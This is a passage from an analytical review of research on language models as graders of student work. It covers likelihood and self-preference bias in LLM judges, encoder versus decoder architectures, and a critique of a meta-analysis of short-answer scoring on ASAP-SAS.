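The measurement also has problems. OpenAI did not provide GPT-3.5's likelihoods, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. The larger of the two biases is therefore a correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and Llama 2's likelihoods. Models trained on similar text probably assign low likelihoods to many of the same sentences, but the substitution weakens the evidence that GPT-3.5's own likelihoods affected its scores. Text length may also affect the result. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every added word, so a grader that gave short sentences higher scores just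 for being short would also get a positive BiasScore.

Ohi and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by replacing the eight random scored examples in the prompt with examples on which the model had been most biased, shown with their human scores. On data-to-text, Llama 2's BiasScore fell from 0.17 to 0.02, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The reduced bias may explain this improvement, although examples of a grader's worst mistakes could improve its scoring for other reasons.

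### Familiarity and self-preference

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when it rated summaries of news articles. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) called this pattern familiarity bias, after the human tendency to like things merely because they are familiar. They grouped the summaries by rating and used a version of GPT-3 to compute each group's mean perplexity. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had a mean perplexity of 8.15, while those it rated 5 had a mean of 5.34. When human experts rated the summaries, the two means were much closer, at 6.80 and 6.36.

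But the gap between GPT-4 and the experts varied a lot by criterion. For consistency, meaning factual agreement with the article, mean perplexity fell from 7.61 at a rating of 2 to 6.06 at a rating of 5 when GPT-4 did the rating, and from 7.42 to 6.43 when the experts did. Consistency is the criterion most like content scoring, and perplexity had only a modestly larger effect on GPT-4's ratings of it than on the experts'. For fluency, the effect was almost the same for both, as the data-to-text results would suggest.

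GPT-4's ratings also varied with the perplexity of the article being summarised, while the experts' ratings did not. This might matter less in a class test, because all the students answer the same question and an unfamiliar reading passage would tend to move all their marks in the same direction.

Related research concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of chatbot responses with people's choices. GPT-4's choice matched theirs 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's.

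Wataoka and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own writing because it has lower perplexity for them than other text. In four of the six open models they tested, the choice between two responses depended on perplexity more strongly than people's choices did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the model had written one of the responses itself. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. However, the researchers could not test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because they could not get its perplexities. In the individual cases they examined, GPT-4's choices often depended on style, such as whether a response began by stating its assumptions.

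In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed a different cause of self-preference, which is models' ability to recognise their own writing. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model to be better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell with the ability. If recognition is the main cause, self-preference is weak evidence of how a grader would treat the misspelled answer, because the grader has no reason to mistake either student's work for its own.

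Newer models still show self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two other models had scored as almost equal in quality. More capable models were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even when content quality was controlled. Neither result shows that perplexity causes the bias.

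*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much perplexity explains. The researchers asked models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a test question, sometimes with the two answers in different languages. For one open model built for judging, they compared its preferences with the difference in perplexity between English and Chinese answers. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the model still leaned towards English, and perplexity explained even less of its bias against languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

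Zhou and colleagues warn that their perplexity figures are noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is. They also did not study the effect of reasoning before judging, which many current models do. Even so, a judge can be biased for reasons largely unrelated to the probability it assigns to the text.

These experiments used news summaries, chatbot responses, résumés, multiple-choice options and sentences generated from databases, but no students' answers to open questions. They make likelihood bias in grading plausible, but a school can't use a BiasScore from database sentences to predict how the answer of the student who wrote "vaper" will be graded.

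### Tests on student work

The closest test on real student work is in mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions from high-school students and had language models write another 224 solutions to the same problems, with instructions to write like students. Experts scored both sets step by step, and four recent models then graded them.

All four models were more accurate on the solutions that language models had written. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of those solutions but on only 37.7% of the students', while GPT-5.2 matched it on 51.6% and 33.9% respectively. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2, which graded both sets badly. A second person scored 50 of the student solutions and agreed exactly with the first on 82% of them, so an unclear rubric can't explain most of the models' errors.

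The students' work was also less probable. Mao and colleagues split the passages that contained errors into steps. For each step, they recorded the highest probability that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, gave to any token, then kept the highest value in each passage. This value was about 0.11 for students and 0.33 for language models. The students' passages also had higher perplexity.

Many of these grading errors went in the opposite direction from likelihood bias, which predicts that improbable answers get marks that are too low. The researchers examined 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In the most common kind of error (26 cases), the model often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20 cases, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. We would expect this from a model that struggles to follow unusual reasoning and gives it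 credit anyway, not from one that penalises improbable text.

Changing the style of the solutions did not close the gap either, so the difficulty seems to be how students reason, not how they write. That counts against Hardy's emphasis on surface form, though it fits a broader worry that models judge unfamiliar work poorly. The comparison doesn't prove that low probability caused the errors, because the students' mistakes were also more varied than the models'.

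Human work isn't always harder to grade. *BenGER* (2026), a test using problems in German law, found that a model's scores differed on average by only 0.01 points from the mean score of blind human reviewers. The model agreed with people better on human-written solutions than on machine-written ones, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.62 for the correctness of the result. There were only five reviewers, so some of these comparisons are uncertain. But if probable text were always easier to grade, agreement should have been higher on the machine-written solutions.

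In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models' marks were more strongly related than human marks to linguistic features, which covered vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion and writing errors. The University of Cambridge, in *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), described this as rewarding "style over substance".

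That description only partly fits likelihood bias. Correct spelling makes a text more probable, but sophisticated vocabulary usually makes it less so, because rare words are harder to predict. A grader that rewarded both would be responding to style without consistently favouring probable text. The same distinction between responding to style and favouring probable text applies to *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that informal and non-native phrasing lowered essay grades.

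All three models that Corsi and colleagues tested also pushed marks towards the middle of the scale, and other current models do the same. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), the models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. This makes likelihood bias harder to measure, because a grader that avoids extreme scores underrates strong essays and overrates weak ones. If the strong essays are less probable because their authors use rarer words, the grader will have a positive BiasScore even if it never responds to probability. The same tendency could hide a real bias if the strong essays are more probable. Rescaling the scores, as Ohi and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

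A direct test would take human-scored student answers, compute each answer's likelihood under the model that grades it, and compare the model's grades for answers of the same quality and length but different likelihoods. None of these studies did that. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), for example, measured how strictly models grade but left the causes for later research.

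### When the essay is AI-written

AI-written essays offer another way to look for likelihood bias, because language models tend to assign high probability to their own text. The question also matters in practice, since a survey cited by Corsi and colleagues found that 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work.

Model graders often give very high marks to essays written by language models. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes an experiment with Estonia's school-leaving exam in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays. A GPT grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and took one point off the other for spelling. The same grader gave students' essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them an average of 13.95.

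The gap might be fair, however, because GPT-4.1 may write better exam essays than most students. Human readers can prefer AI essays too. In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three university students of Korean scored 24 essays by language models and six by school students. The models' essays averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the school students' essays 53.44. Spelling and an appropriate formal style accounted for 44.7% of the difference, while the school students did best on natural Korean phrasing and original content. The readers had helped write the rubric, which gave half its points to expression. So a high mark for an AI essay may reflect the rubric rather than a bias in the grader.

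A fairer test is to have people and a model grade the same AI-written text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) did this with language models' answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave every answer a higher score than the human examining committee did. GPT-4o and the committee were close on style and language but far apart on legal substance, where GPT-4o largely overlooked weaknesses the committee had pointed out. Hardy would predict this pattern, though the evidence comes from one exam and a model from 2024.

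But graders that aren't language models can overrate AI writing too. Zhong and colleagues had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the GRE. Professional raters, who didn't know that AI had written the essays, scored them from 0 to 6, as did e-rater, an older scoring engine that relies on designed features. On average, e-rater scored every model's essays higher than the human raters did. GPT-4o's essays got 4.67 from the human raters and 5.32 from e-rater, while the original Llama's got 1.82 and 4.04. Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater's features work well for human essays but fail on essays with nearly perfect language and shallow content.

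Likelihood bias could in principle also affect models that weren't trained to predict the next token. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, trained several kinds of scorer on essays by people and then used them on essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scorers built on the encoders BERT and RoBERTa rated the GPT essays 10–15% higher on average than the human ones. Older neural networks and feature-based scorers rated the human essays considerably higher. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that the encoders may rate GPT's writing higher because it resembles their pretraining text. If so, training a model to fill in missing words can produce the same preference as training it to predict the next one, and choosing an encoder over a decoder would not remove the bias.

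## Whether reading left to right weakens a grader

Choosing an encoder may not remove likelihood bias, but Hardy also prefers one because, in the third step of the argument, a model that reads in one direction is worse at combining evidence spread across an answer. Whether that is true depends on what a decoder can use when it produces a score.

### What each token can draw on

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other tokens. The word "it" in "so it turnd bak in to likwid" starts with much the same numbers as any other "it", but after several layers its representation may reflect that "it" refers to water vapour.

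Researchers call a decoder's restriction to earlier tokens causal attention, and an encoder's use of the whole text bidirectional attention. If $h_t$ is the representation of token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, then

$$h_t^{\text{causal}} = f(x_1, \dots, x_t) \qquad h_t^{\text{bidirectional}} = f(x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

Suppose a prompt contains a textbook passage about water vapour, then the rubric, then a student's answer, and ends with the word "Score:".

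| Tokens in | A decoder can draw on | An encoder can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Earlier words of the passage | Everything |
| Rubric | Passage, earlier words of the rubric | Everything |
| Answer | Passage, rubric, earlier words of the answer | Everything |
| "Score:" | Everything | Everything |

A decoder predicts the score from the final position, which can draw on the whole prompt, including all of the answer.

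A decoder can't revise its representation of a word after reading later words. Suppose a student writes, "The water leaked through the glass. That's what I used to think, but really it came from the air." An encoder's representation of "leaked" can reflect the student's later rejection of the idea, while a decoder's is the same as if the student had stopped after the first sentence. The decoder has to make the correction later, at "used to think" or at the final position, where both sentences are available. Hardy's claim is in effect that decoders often fail to make such corrections.

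### How the order of a prompt changes the result

Decoders can do much worse when the parts of a prompt come in an unhelpful order. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoders multiple-choice reading tests. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 54.5% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

Ok and Lee ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap. The first was that the models were just unfamiliar with the second format, but then instruction tuning should have changed the gap, and it was nearly the same in base and instruction-tuned models. The second was that the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, but they could repeat them correctly about 95% of the time.

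The remaining explanation is causal attention. When the options come before the passage, their representations contain no information from it, so the model has to compare all four options with the passage at the final position. To test this, Ok and Lee blocked the options from drawing on the passage in the better, passage-first format, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. In the worse, options-first format, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered halved the gap between the formats, because the new tokens could draw on both the passage and the options.

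Models with bidirectional attention should not have this problem. Ok and Lee report almost no gap for BERT and similar encoders, but these encoders scored between 21% and 24% on four-option questions in both formats, no better than guessing. Models that could do the task provide better evidence. Flan-T5, which reads the prompt with an encoder and answers with a decoder, had a gap of 2.3 points. Two versions of Dream, a model with mostly bidirectional attention, scored about 78% in both formats.

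It isn't obvious whether the rubric or the student's answer should come first in a grading prompt. The rubric's score levels are rather like the answer options, and the student's answer is like the passage needed to choose between them. If that comparison holds, putting the rubric first is the less helpful order, and repeating the rubric after the answer might improve the scores. But putting the rubric first lets the model process each word of the answer with the criteria already available. Ok and Lee did not test grading. They also found gaps of only 6 to 7 points on the tests with short passages, compared with 21 to 25 on those with longer ones, so order may matter less for an answer of two or three sentences.

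### Filling in blanks

Encoders and decoders also differ in what they learn to predict. The fill-in-the-blank method that Google used for BERT is masked-word training, and developers usually choose the hidden tokens at random. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the loss as a sum over the set $M$ of hidden positions:

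$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

If "air" is hidden in the sentence "The drops came from the air because the vapour in it cooled against the glass," an encoder can use the explanation that follows to predict it, but a decoder has only "The drops came from the".

Like next-token training, masked-word training gives each predicted token the same weight, and most of the tokens it hides are as routine as the "ades" in "Melquíades". So the objection that a few important tokens have little effect on the average loss applies to it too. Masked-word training lets the model use context from the right, but the model learns from fewer tokens, since only the hidden ones count towards the loss.

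The attention pattern and the training objective usually go together. Next-token training requires causal attention, because a model that could see the whole text could copy the next token instead of predicting it, while masked-word training can use the text on both sides. Hardy attributes the encoders' lead to masked pretraining and bidirectional representation together. But researchers can at least partly separate the objective from the attention pattern by removing the causal restriction after next-token training.

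### Matched pairs of encoders and decoders

Most comparisons of encoders and decoders use models that also differ in size, training data and much else. To avoid this, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, built Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders in six matched sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same training data, the same number of layers and almost the same training recipe, and differed only in their attention pattern and objective.

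The most relevant test for grading is MNLI, in which a model reads two pieces of text and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A grader makes a similar judgement when it decides whether "the water was alredy in the air as vaper" implies that the water came from the air. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the encoder scored higher than the decoder at every size. The encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3%, while the decoder with 1 billion scored 89.9%.

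Weller and colleagues then tried to convert each type into the other by training it further on the opposite objective, for 50 billion tokens in most cases. The table gives accuracy on MNLI for four of the six sizes:

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder converted to encoder | Encoder converted to decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
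| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

Converting a decoder into an encoder barely improved its accuracy on this test, and at the two largest sizes accuracy fell. At all six sizes, encoders converted into decoders did better than decoders converted into encoders. If reading direction during the test mattered most, the results should have been the reverse. The encoders' advantage seems to come mainly from their long initial pretraining, but that pretraining combined masked words with bidirectional attention, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

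The suite also provides less evidence about large models. Its 1-billion-parameter models had only a third of the training data that the smaller ones had, and decoders such as GPT-5.2 are far larger than any model in the suite. Decoders were also much better at tasks that require generating text. On trivia questions answered from memory, for example, the largest decoder scored 29.3% and the largest encoder 7.6%. Part of that difference arises because encoders are awkward to use for generating text.

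### When next-token training helps an encoder

Two sets of experiments found that adding some next-token training to an encoder's training can improve the encoder. If next-token training steered models away from meaning, it should make the encoder worse.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention, including those pretrained by next-token prediction, so any remaining difference had to come from pretraining. Models pretrained to predict masked words usually did better, especially at classifying texts and answering questions about them, but those pretrained by next-token prediction did as well or better at labelling individual words, such as names.

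Combining next-token prediction with masked-word training gave the best results. With the same total amount of training, models that spent the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masked words reliably beat models trained only on masked words. In another experiment, fully trained models of each type, next-token and masked-word, received more masked-word training. The next-token model ended up clearly ahead on classification.

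This conflicts with the Ettin results, in which converted decoders never caught up on MNLI. Weller and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for initial pretraining, while most of the Ettin models had about 2 trillion. Next-token models learn from every token, so they improve faster early on, and masked-word models may overtake them only later. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saw next-token models lead early and then level off, which fits this explanation.

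But a later experiment found that a period of next-token training helped encoders that had already finished their pretraining. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and its French counterpart to medical text. One version of each model trained on masked words throughout. The other switched to causal attention and next-token prediction, then returned to bidirectional attention and masked words for a final phase a tenth as long. Both versions used the same data and amount of computation.

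The detour raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points on eight French medical tasks and by 0.3 to 0.8 points on eleven English ones. Touchent and de la Clergerie traced the benefit to the network's lowest layers. When they froze the lowest eight of 22 layers during the detour, the French model did no better than the one trained only on masked words. When they froze a block of middle layers instead, the benefit remained.

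These tasks were to find disease names and assign codes to clinical documents, not to judge explanations, and the gains in English were small. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training pulls a model towards surface form and away from content. Both sets of experiments fit a more modest reading, which is that next-token prediction teaches a model much that is useful for understanding text, and training on masked words with bidirectional attention then adds something it lacks.

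### Encoders and decoders on student answers

In grading experiments, researchers have often fine-tuned the encoder but only prompted the decoder. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, compared them this way on two biology questions for Israeli high-school students, about why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. The rubric lists ten ideas that an answer should contain, and an expert marked each as present or absent.

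The encoder was DictaBERT, a Hebrew relative of BERT. The researchers fine-tuned it on answers from 669 students, with a separate classifier for each idea. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 instructions and ten scored examples for each idea. A second human expert also marked the 152 test answers to each question. The table gives the average number of ideas, out of ten, on which each grader disagreed with the first expert about the smoking question:

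| Grader | Answers with no ideas | Answers with five | Answers with all ten | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| DictaBERT, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.10 | 2.70 | 0.09 | 1.66 |

All the models had the most trouble grading answers of middling quality, and the prompted GPT models had far more trouble with them than the encoder did. The second expert had no such trouble, so ambiguity in the answers doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty. Students with partial understanding, who may have the most to gain from accurate feedback, would get the least reliable marks.

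Hardy's third step could explain this pattern, because a half-right answer mixes sound and unsound ideas that a grader has to separate. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues point instead to the amount of scored data each model had. Their best evidence comes from GPT-4o, which they tested with different numbers of examples. On answers about smoking with five ideas, it disagreed with the expert on 3.5 ideas with two examples and 2.4 with ten. Its architecture didn't change, so reading direction can't explain the improvement. But going from six examples to ten made little overall difference, so we can't assume that hundreds more in the prompt would have closed the gap.

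Other results also fit poorly with reading direction as the explanation. On anaemia answers that contained all ten ideas, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agreed with the expert completely, while the encoder disagreed on more than one idea per answer. Claude was the best of the prompted models on smoking but by far the worst on anaemia, where it credited answers that contained none of the ideas with an average of 5.6. The two questions share a rubric and require similar reasoning, and the researchers had written the prompts for GPT-4o, so a poor match between prompt and model seems a more likely cause than causal attention.

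A fairer comparison would fine-tune both types. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, did so while looking for a reliable scorer for a system that rewrites student work. They used two sets of human-scored writing: CLASSE, which contains schoolchildren's summaries of reading passages, and DREsS, which contains essays by university students learning English. The table gives each model's QWK against human scores, averaged over the criteria in each set:

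| Grader | CLASSE | DREsS |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.551 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 0.624 | 0.601 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 0.464 | 0.251 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.521 | 0.232 |

When both types were fine-tuned, the decoder did better than the encoder, ModernBERT, on seven of the eight criteria. Its lead was large on whether a summary captures the main idea of the passage, with a QWK of 0.683 against ModernBERT's 0.566. That criterion depends on content, where Hardy would expect a decoder to struggle. ModernBERT did better only on wording, by 0.02. Comparing the fine-tuned encoder with either prompted decoder would instead suggest that encoders are better graders.

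But the decoder had other advantages. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1-mini, but it is almost certainly much larger than the ModernBERT model tested, which has about 150 million parameters. GPT-4.1-mini was also prompted to justify each score before giving it, which an encoder can't do.

Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, came closer to a like-for-like test. They fine-tuned two encoders and four small Llama decoders on German students' answers to science and mathematics questions. In their main method, the model reads an answer together with the description of each score level and rates how well they match. The best-matching level becomes the score. None of the fine-tuned models has to generate text.

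The reported scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives each score level equal weight. For marking answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, the best scores on questions from the training set were 72.1 for encoders and 76.7 for decoders. On new questions, the best scores were 62.2 for encoders and 69.5 for decoders. GPT-5-mini, a decoder, scored 66.1 on the new questions without fine-tuning. Prompting a good decoder with a new question's rubric therefore worked better than fine-tuning an encoder on old questions.

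Sun and colleagues also added the question and a sample solution to the input. On unseen questions, this lowered one encoder's score from 62.2 to 55.8 and barely changed the other's, but it raised the best decoder's score from 62.6 to 69.5. If bidirectional attention made a model better at combining evidence from different parts of the input, the encoders should have gained more from the extra material. However, the decoders, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, were much larger than the encoders, and their size may have allowed them to use it.

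### Direction, objective, size and fine-tuning

Of the four possible causes of an encoder advantage, fine-tuning has the largest measured effect on grading. It raised GPT-4.1-mini's QWK by 0.16 on the summaries and by 0.35 on the essays. A difference of that size could easily determine which model scores higher when an experiment compares a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted decoder.

The encoder's pretraining has a smaller effect. In the Ettin suite, encoders scored two to four percentage points higher on MNLI than decoders of equal size. Results from the converted models suggest that little of this gain comes from reading direction at test time, but nobody has cleanly separated how much of the rest comes from masked-word prediction and how much from bidirectional attention during pretraining. Reading direction clearly matters when a prompt's parts are in a bad order, but there is no good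 evidence that it matters much for a short answer in a well-ordered prompt.

In the Ettin suite, an encoder still outperformed a decoder with two and a half times as many parameters on MNLI, but the decoders that schools might use for grading are often many times larger than the available encoders. This size advantage may explain much of the decoders' success against fine-tuned encoders. Their wins therefore show that a model trained to predict the next token can beat an encoder at grading, but not that next-token training is better for grading.

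The average decoder penalty in Hardy's meta-analysis could therefore reflect how researchers used the models as much as how the models read. A fairly small experiment could separate the two effects by fine-tuning each Ettin pair on the same human-scored answers and comparing the results.

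## The meta-analysis of short-answer scoring

The decoder penalty comes entirely from results on ASAP-SAS, the public dataset from the 2012 competition. It contains about 22,000 answers to ten questions, each with a human score from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. Five questions test science. The other five test reading, two with a literary passage and three with an informational one. The average answer length ranges from 24 to 59 tokens, depending on the question. Researchers have used the dataset for more than a decade, so an encoder from 2019 can be compared with a chatbot from 2025 on the same questions.

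### How Hardy chose the studies

Hardy searched five databases for the dataset's name and found 205 different papers. Of these, 92 used a pretrained transformer, the kind of network used in BERT and GPT, and 75 tested one on ASAP-SAS in some form. To qualify, a study had to report QWK for all ten questions or publish enough results for Hardy to calculate it. Hardy left out ensembles, which combine the scores of several models, and results repeated from other papers.

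The eight remaining studies supply 890 results. Each result is the QWK of one model, used in one way, on one question. The count of eight doesn't match the account of the selection, which describes nine qualifying studies and three exclusions and so would leave six.

Many of the rejected studies reported only some of the questions or used a measure other than QWK. Hardy accuses them of "shielding null or 'bad' results". That may be true of some, but researchers can have ordinary reasons for using part of a dataset. *RubricWorld* (2026), which describes a method for improving the rubrics that model graders use, covers only the first question. Its stated reason is that each of that question's four score levels has enough answers for the planned analysis, and it makes no claim about the other nine questions. Still, if researchers tend to drop the questions their models score badly, published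 averages will be too high, so requiring all ten was sensible, even though it left only eight studies.

### What the regression estimates

Equal changes in QWK are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 removes a fifth of the remaining disagreement, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 removes two thirds of it. Hardy therefore converts each QWK, $\kappa$, with the Fisher transform, which stretches the top of the scale:

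$$y = \operatorname{atanh}(\kappa) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}\right)$$

On this new scale, usually called the z scale, the first improvement is worth 0.14 and the second 0.58.

The 890 results are not 890 independent pieces of evidence. Results from one study share its prompts, its data handling and its mistakes. A multilevel regression allows for this by giving each study, each model and each training approach an adjustment of its own. In the fullest version, every one of them has a separate adjustment for each question:

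$$y = x\beta + u_{\text{model, question}} + u_{\text{study, question}} + u_{\text{training, question}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ holds the variables of interest, such as whether the model is a decoder, and $\beta$ holds their effects. The $u$ terms are the adjustments, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Hardy estimated this version twice, once with standard frequentist methods and once with Bayesian ones, which add mild assumptions about plausible values and so cope better with a small number of studies. The table gives both sets of estimates as published, after conversion with tanh, the inverse of the Fisher transform:

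| Variable | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) | Frequentist estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question | −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.03) | −0.23 (−0.26 to −0.21) |
| Decoder | −0.37 (−0.58 to −0.14) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.04) |
| Model size, logarithm | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.10) | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) |
| Agreement between human raters | 0.00 (−0.27 to 0.28) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Vocabulary size, squared | −0.06 (−0.11 to 0.00) | −0.06 (−0.12 to −0.01) |

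For values near zero, the conversion changes almost nothing. It matters slightly for the Bayesian decoder estimate, which is −0.39 on the z scale.

Hardy uses agreement between human raters to measure how hard a question is for people to score. Hardy finds no relation between this agreement and how well models score the same question, and warns against assuming that models struggle where people do. The warning is sensible, but the dataset provides only ten values of human agreement, one per question, and the Bayesian interval includes fairly strong relations in both directions.

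The vocabulary in the last row is the set of tokens a model can recognise. A negative squared term means performance rises with vocabulary size up to a point and then levels off or falls. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary breaks children's spellings into too many fragments, while a very large one contains tokens that rarely appeared in training. This is plausible, but the squared term is indistinguishable from zero in four of the six frequentist models. Vocabulary is also correlated with other differences between models. For example, every result that used WordPiece, BERT's method of dividing text into tokens, came from an encoder.

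### How large the decoder penalty is

In the abstract, Hardy reports that decoders "underperform encoders by 0.37". This figure is tanh(0.39), not a fall of 0.37 in QWK. The tanh function converts a position on the z scale into a QWK, so the effect of a penalty on QWK depends on where the grader starts. A penalty of 0.39 on the z scale would lower QWK by 0.37 if it took a grader from 0.37 to 0, but good graders start much higher, so they would lose less.

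A realistic starting point is 0.78, which is about what the regression predicts for an encoder on a science question when the other variables are at their reference values:

$$\operatorname{atanh}(0.78) \approx 1.05 \qquad 1.05 - 0.39 = 0.66 \qquad \tanh(0.66) \approx 0.58$$

The penalty is therefore about 0.20, which is still enough to take a grader from above the common pass mark of 0.70 to well below it. But the Bayesian interval is wide, and the same calculation at its two ends gives the decoder a QWK from 0.37 to 0.72. The frequentist estimate of −0.14 would lower the QWK only to 0.72, and its interval includes zero.

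Hardy fitted six frequentist models, whose decoder estimates ranged from −0.14 to −0.46. Only the two simplest models had intervals that excluded zero. The fullest model has 175 parameters, a lot for eight studies, so Hardy estimated it again with Bayesian methods. Every estimate is negative, and Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of the coefficients, not their size, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.37 reported in the abstract.

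The coefficient also compares a decoder with an encoder of the same size, and the data contain hardly any such pairs. Most of the encoders have a few hundred million parameters or fewer, while the decoders typically have billions. If the regression measures size as Hardy's table of studies does, with each unit a tenfold increase, going from BERT's 110 million parameters to the 1.8 trillion that Hardy assumes for GPT-4 adds about 0.25 on the z scale, which would offset well over half the decoder penalty. So the penalty is partly an extrapolation to large encoders that nobody tested.

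### The question about Rose

Hardy looks most closely at question 7, which asks for a trait of the character Rose. Human raters agreed with each other more on this question than on any other, with a QWK of 0.968. The best model reached 0.734, and GPT-4 only 0.495.

The difficulty was the word "trait". A trait is a lasting part of someone's character, but some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a feeling or an action in one scene. These answers score 0 under the rubric. Hardy tried several prompts and found that the models often accepted such words as traits. Giving the models the whole passage, more detailed instructions and space to reason made little difference. Hardy calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no counts.

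This example fits Hardy's theory quite well. "Rose is frustrated" has the same form as "Rose is selfless", so a grader that relied on form would accept both. But a grader that understood the difference between a feeling and a trait might also accept both if it used "trait" loosely, as people often do in conversation. Human raters usually train on sample answers before they score, which would teach them how strictly to apply the term. A fine-tuned model can learn the same convention from scored answers, but a prompted one has only its instructions and perhaps a few examples.

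All the GPT-4 results in the meta-analysis come from prompting. The difference between 0.495 and 0.734 may therefore reflect a lack of scored examples more than a preference for surface form. This explanation fits the remaining difference between 0.734 and 0.968 less well, because the best models had plenty of scored answers to learn from.

### Prompted decoders and fine-tuned encoders

The whole dataset has the same imbalance. The table sorts the 890 results by type of model and by whether researchers had adjusted the model's weights on scored answers. It counts XLNet, which has features of both types, as an encoder.

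| | Encoder results | Decoder results |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 320 | 80 |
| Only prompted | 0 | 490 |

Every encoder had been trained on human scores, but 86% of the decoder results came from models that had not. Fine-tuning alone can make a difference about as large as the decoder penalty, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini in McNichols and colleagues' experiment.

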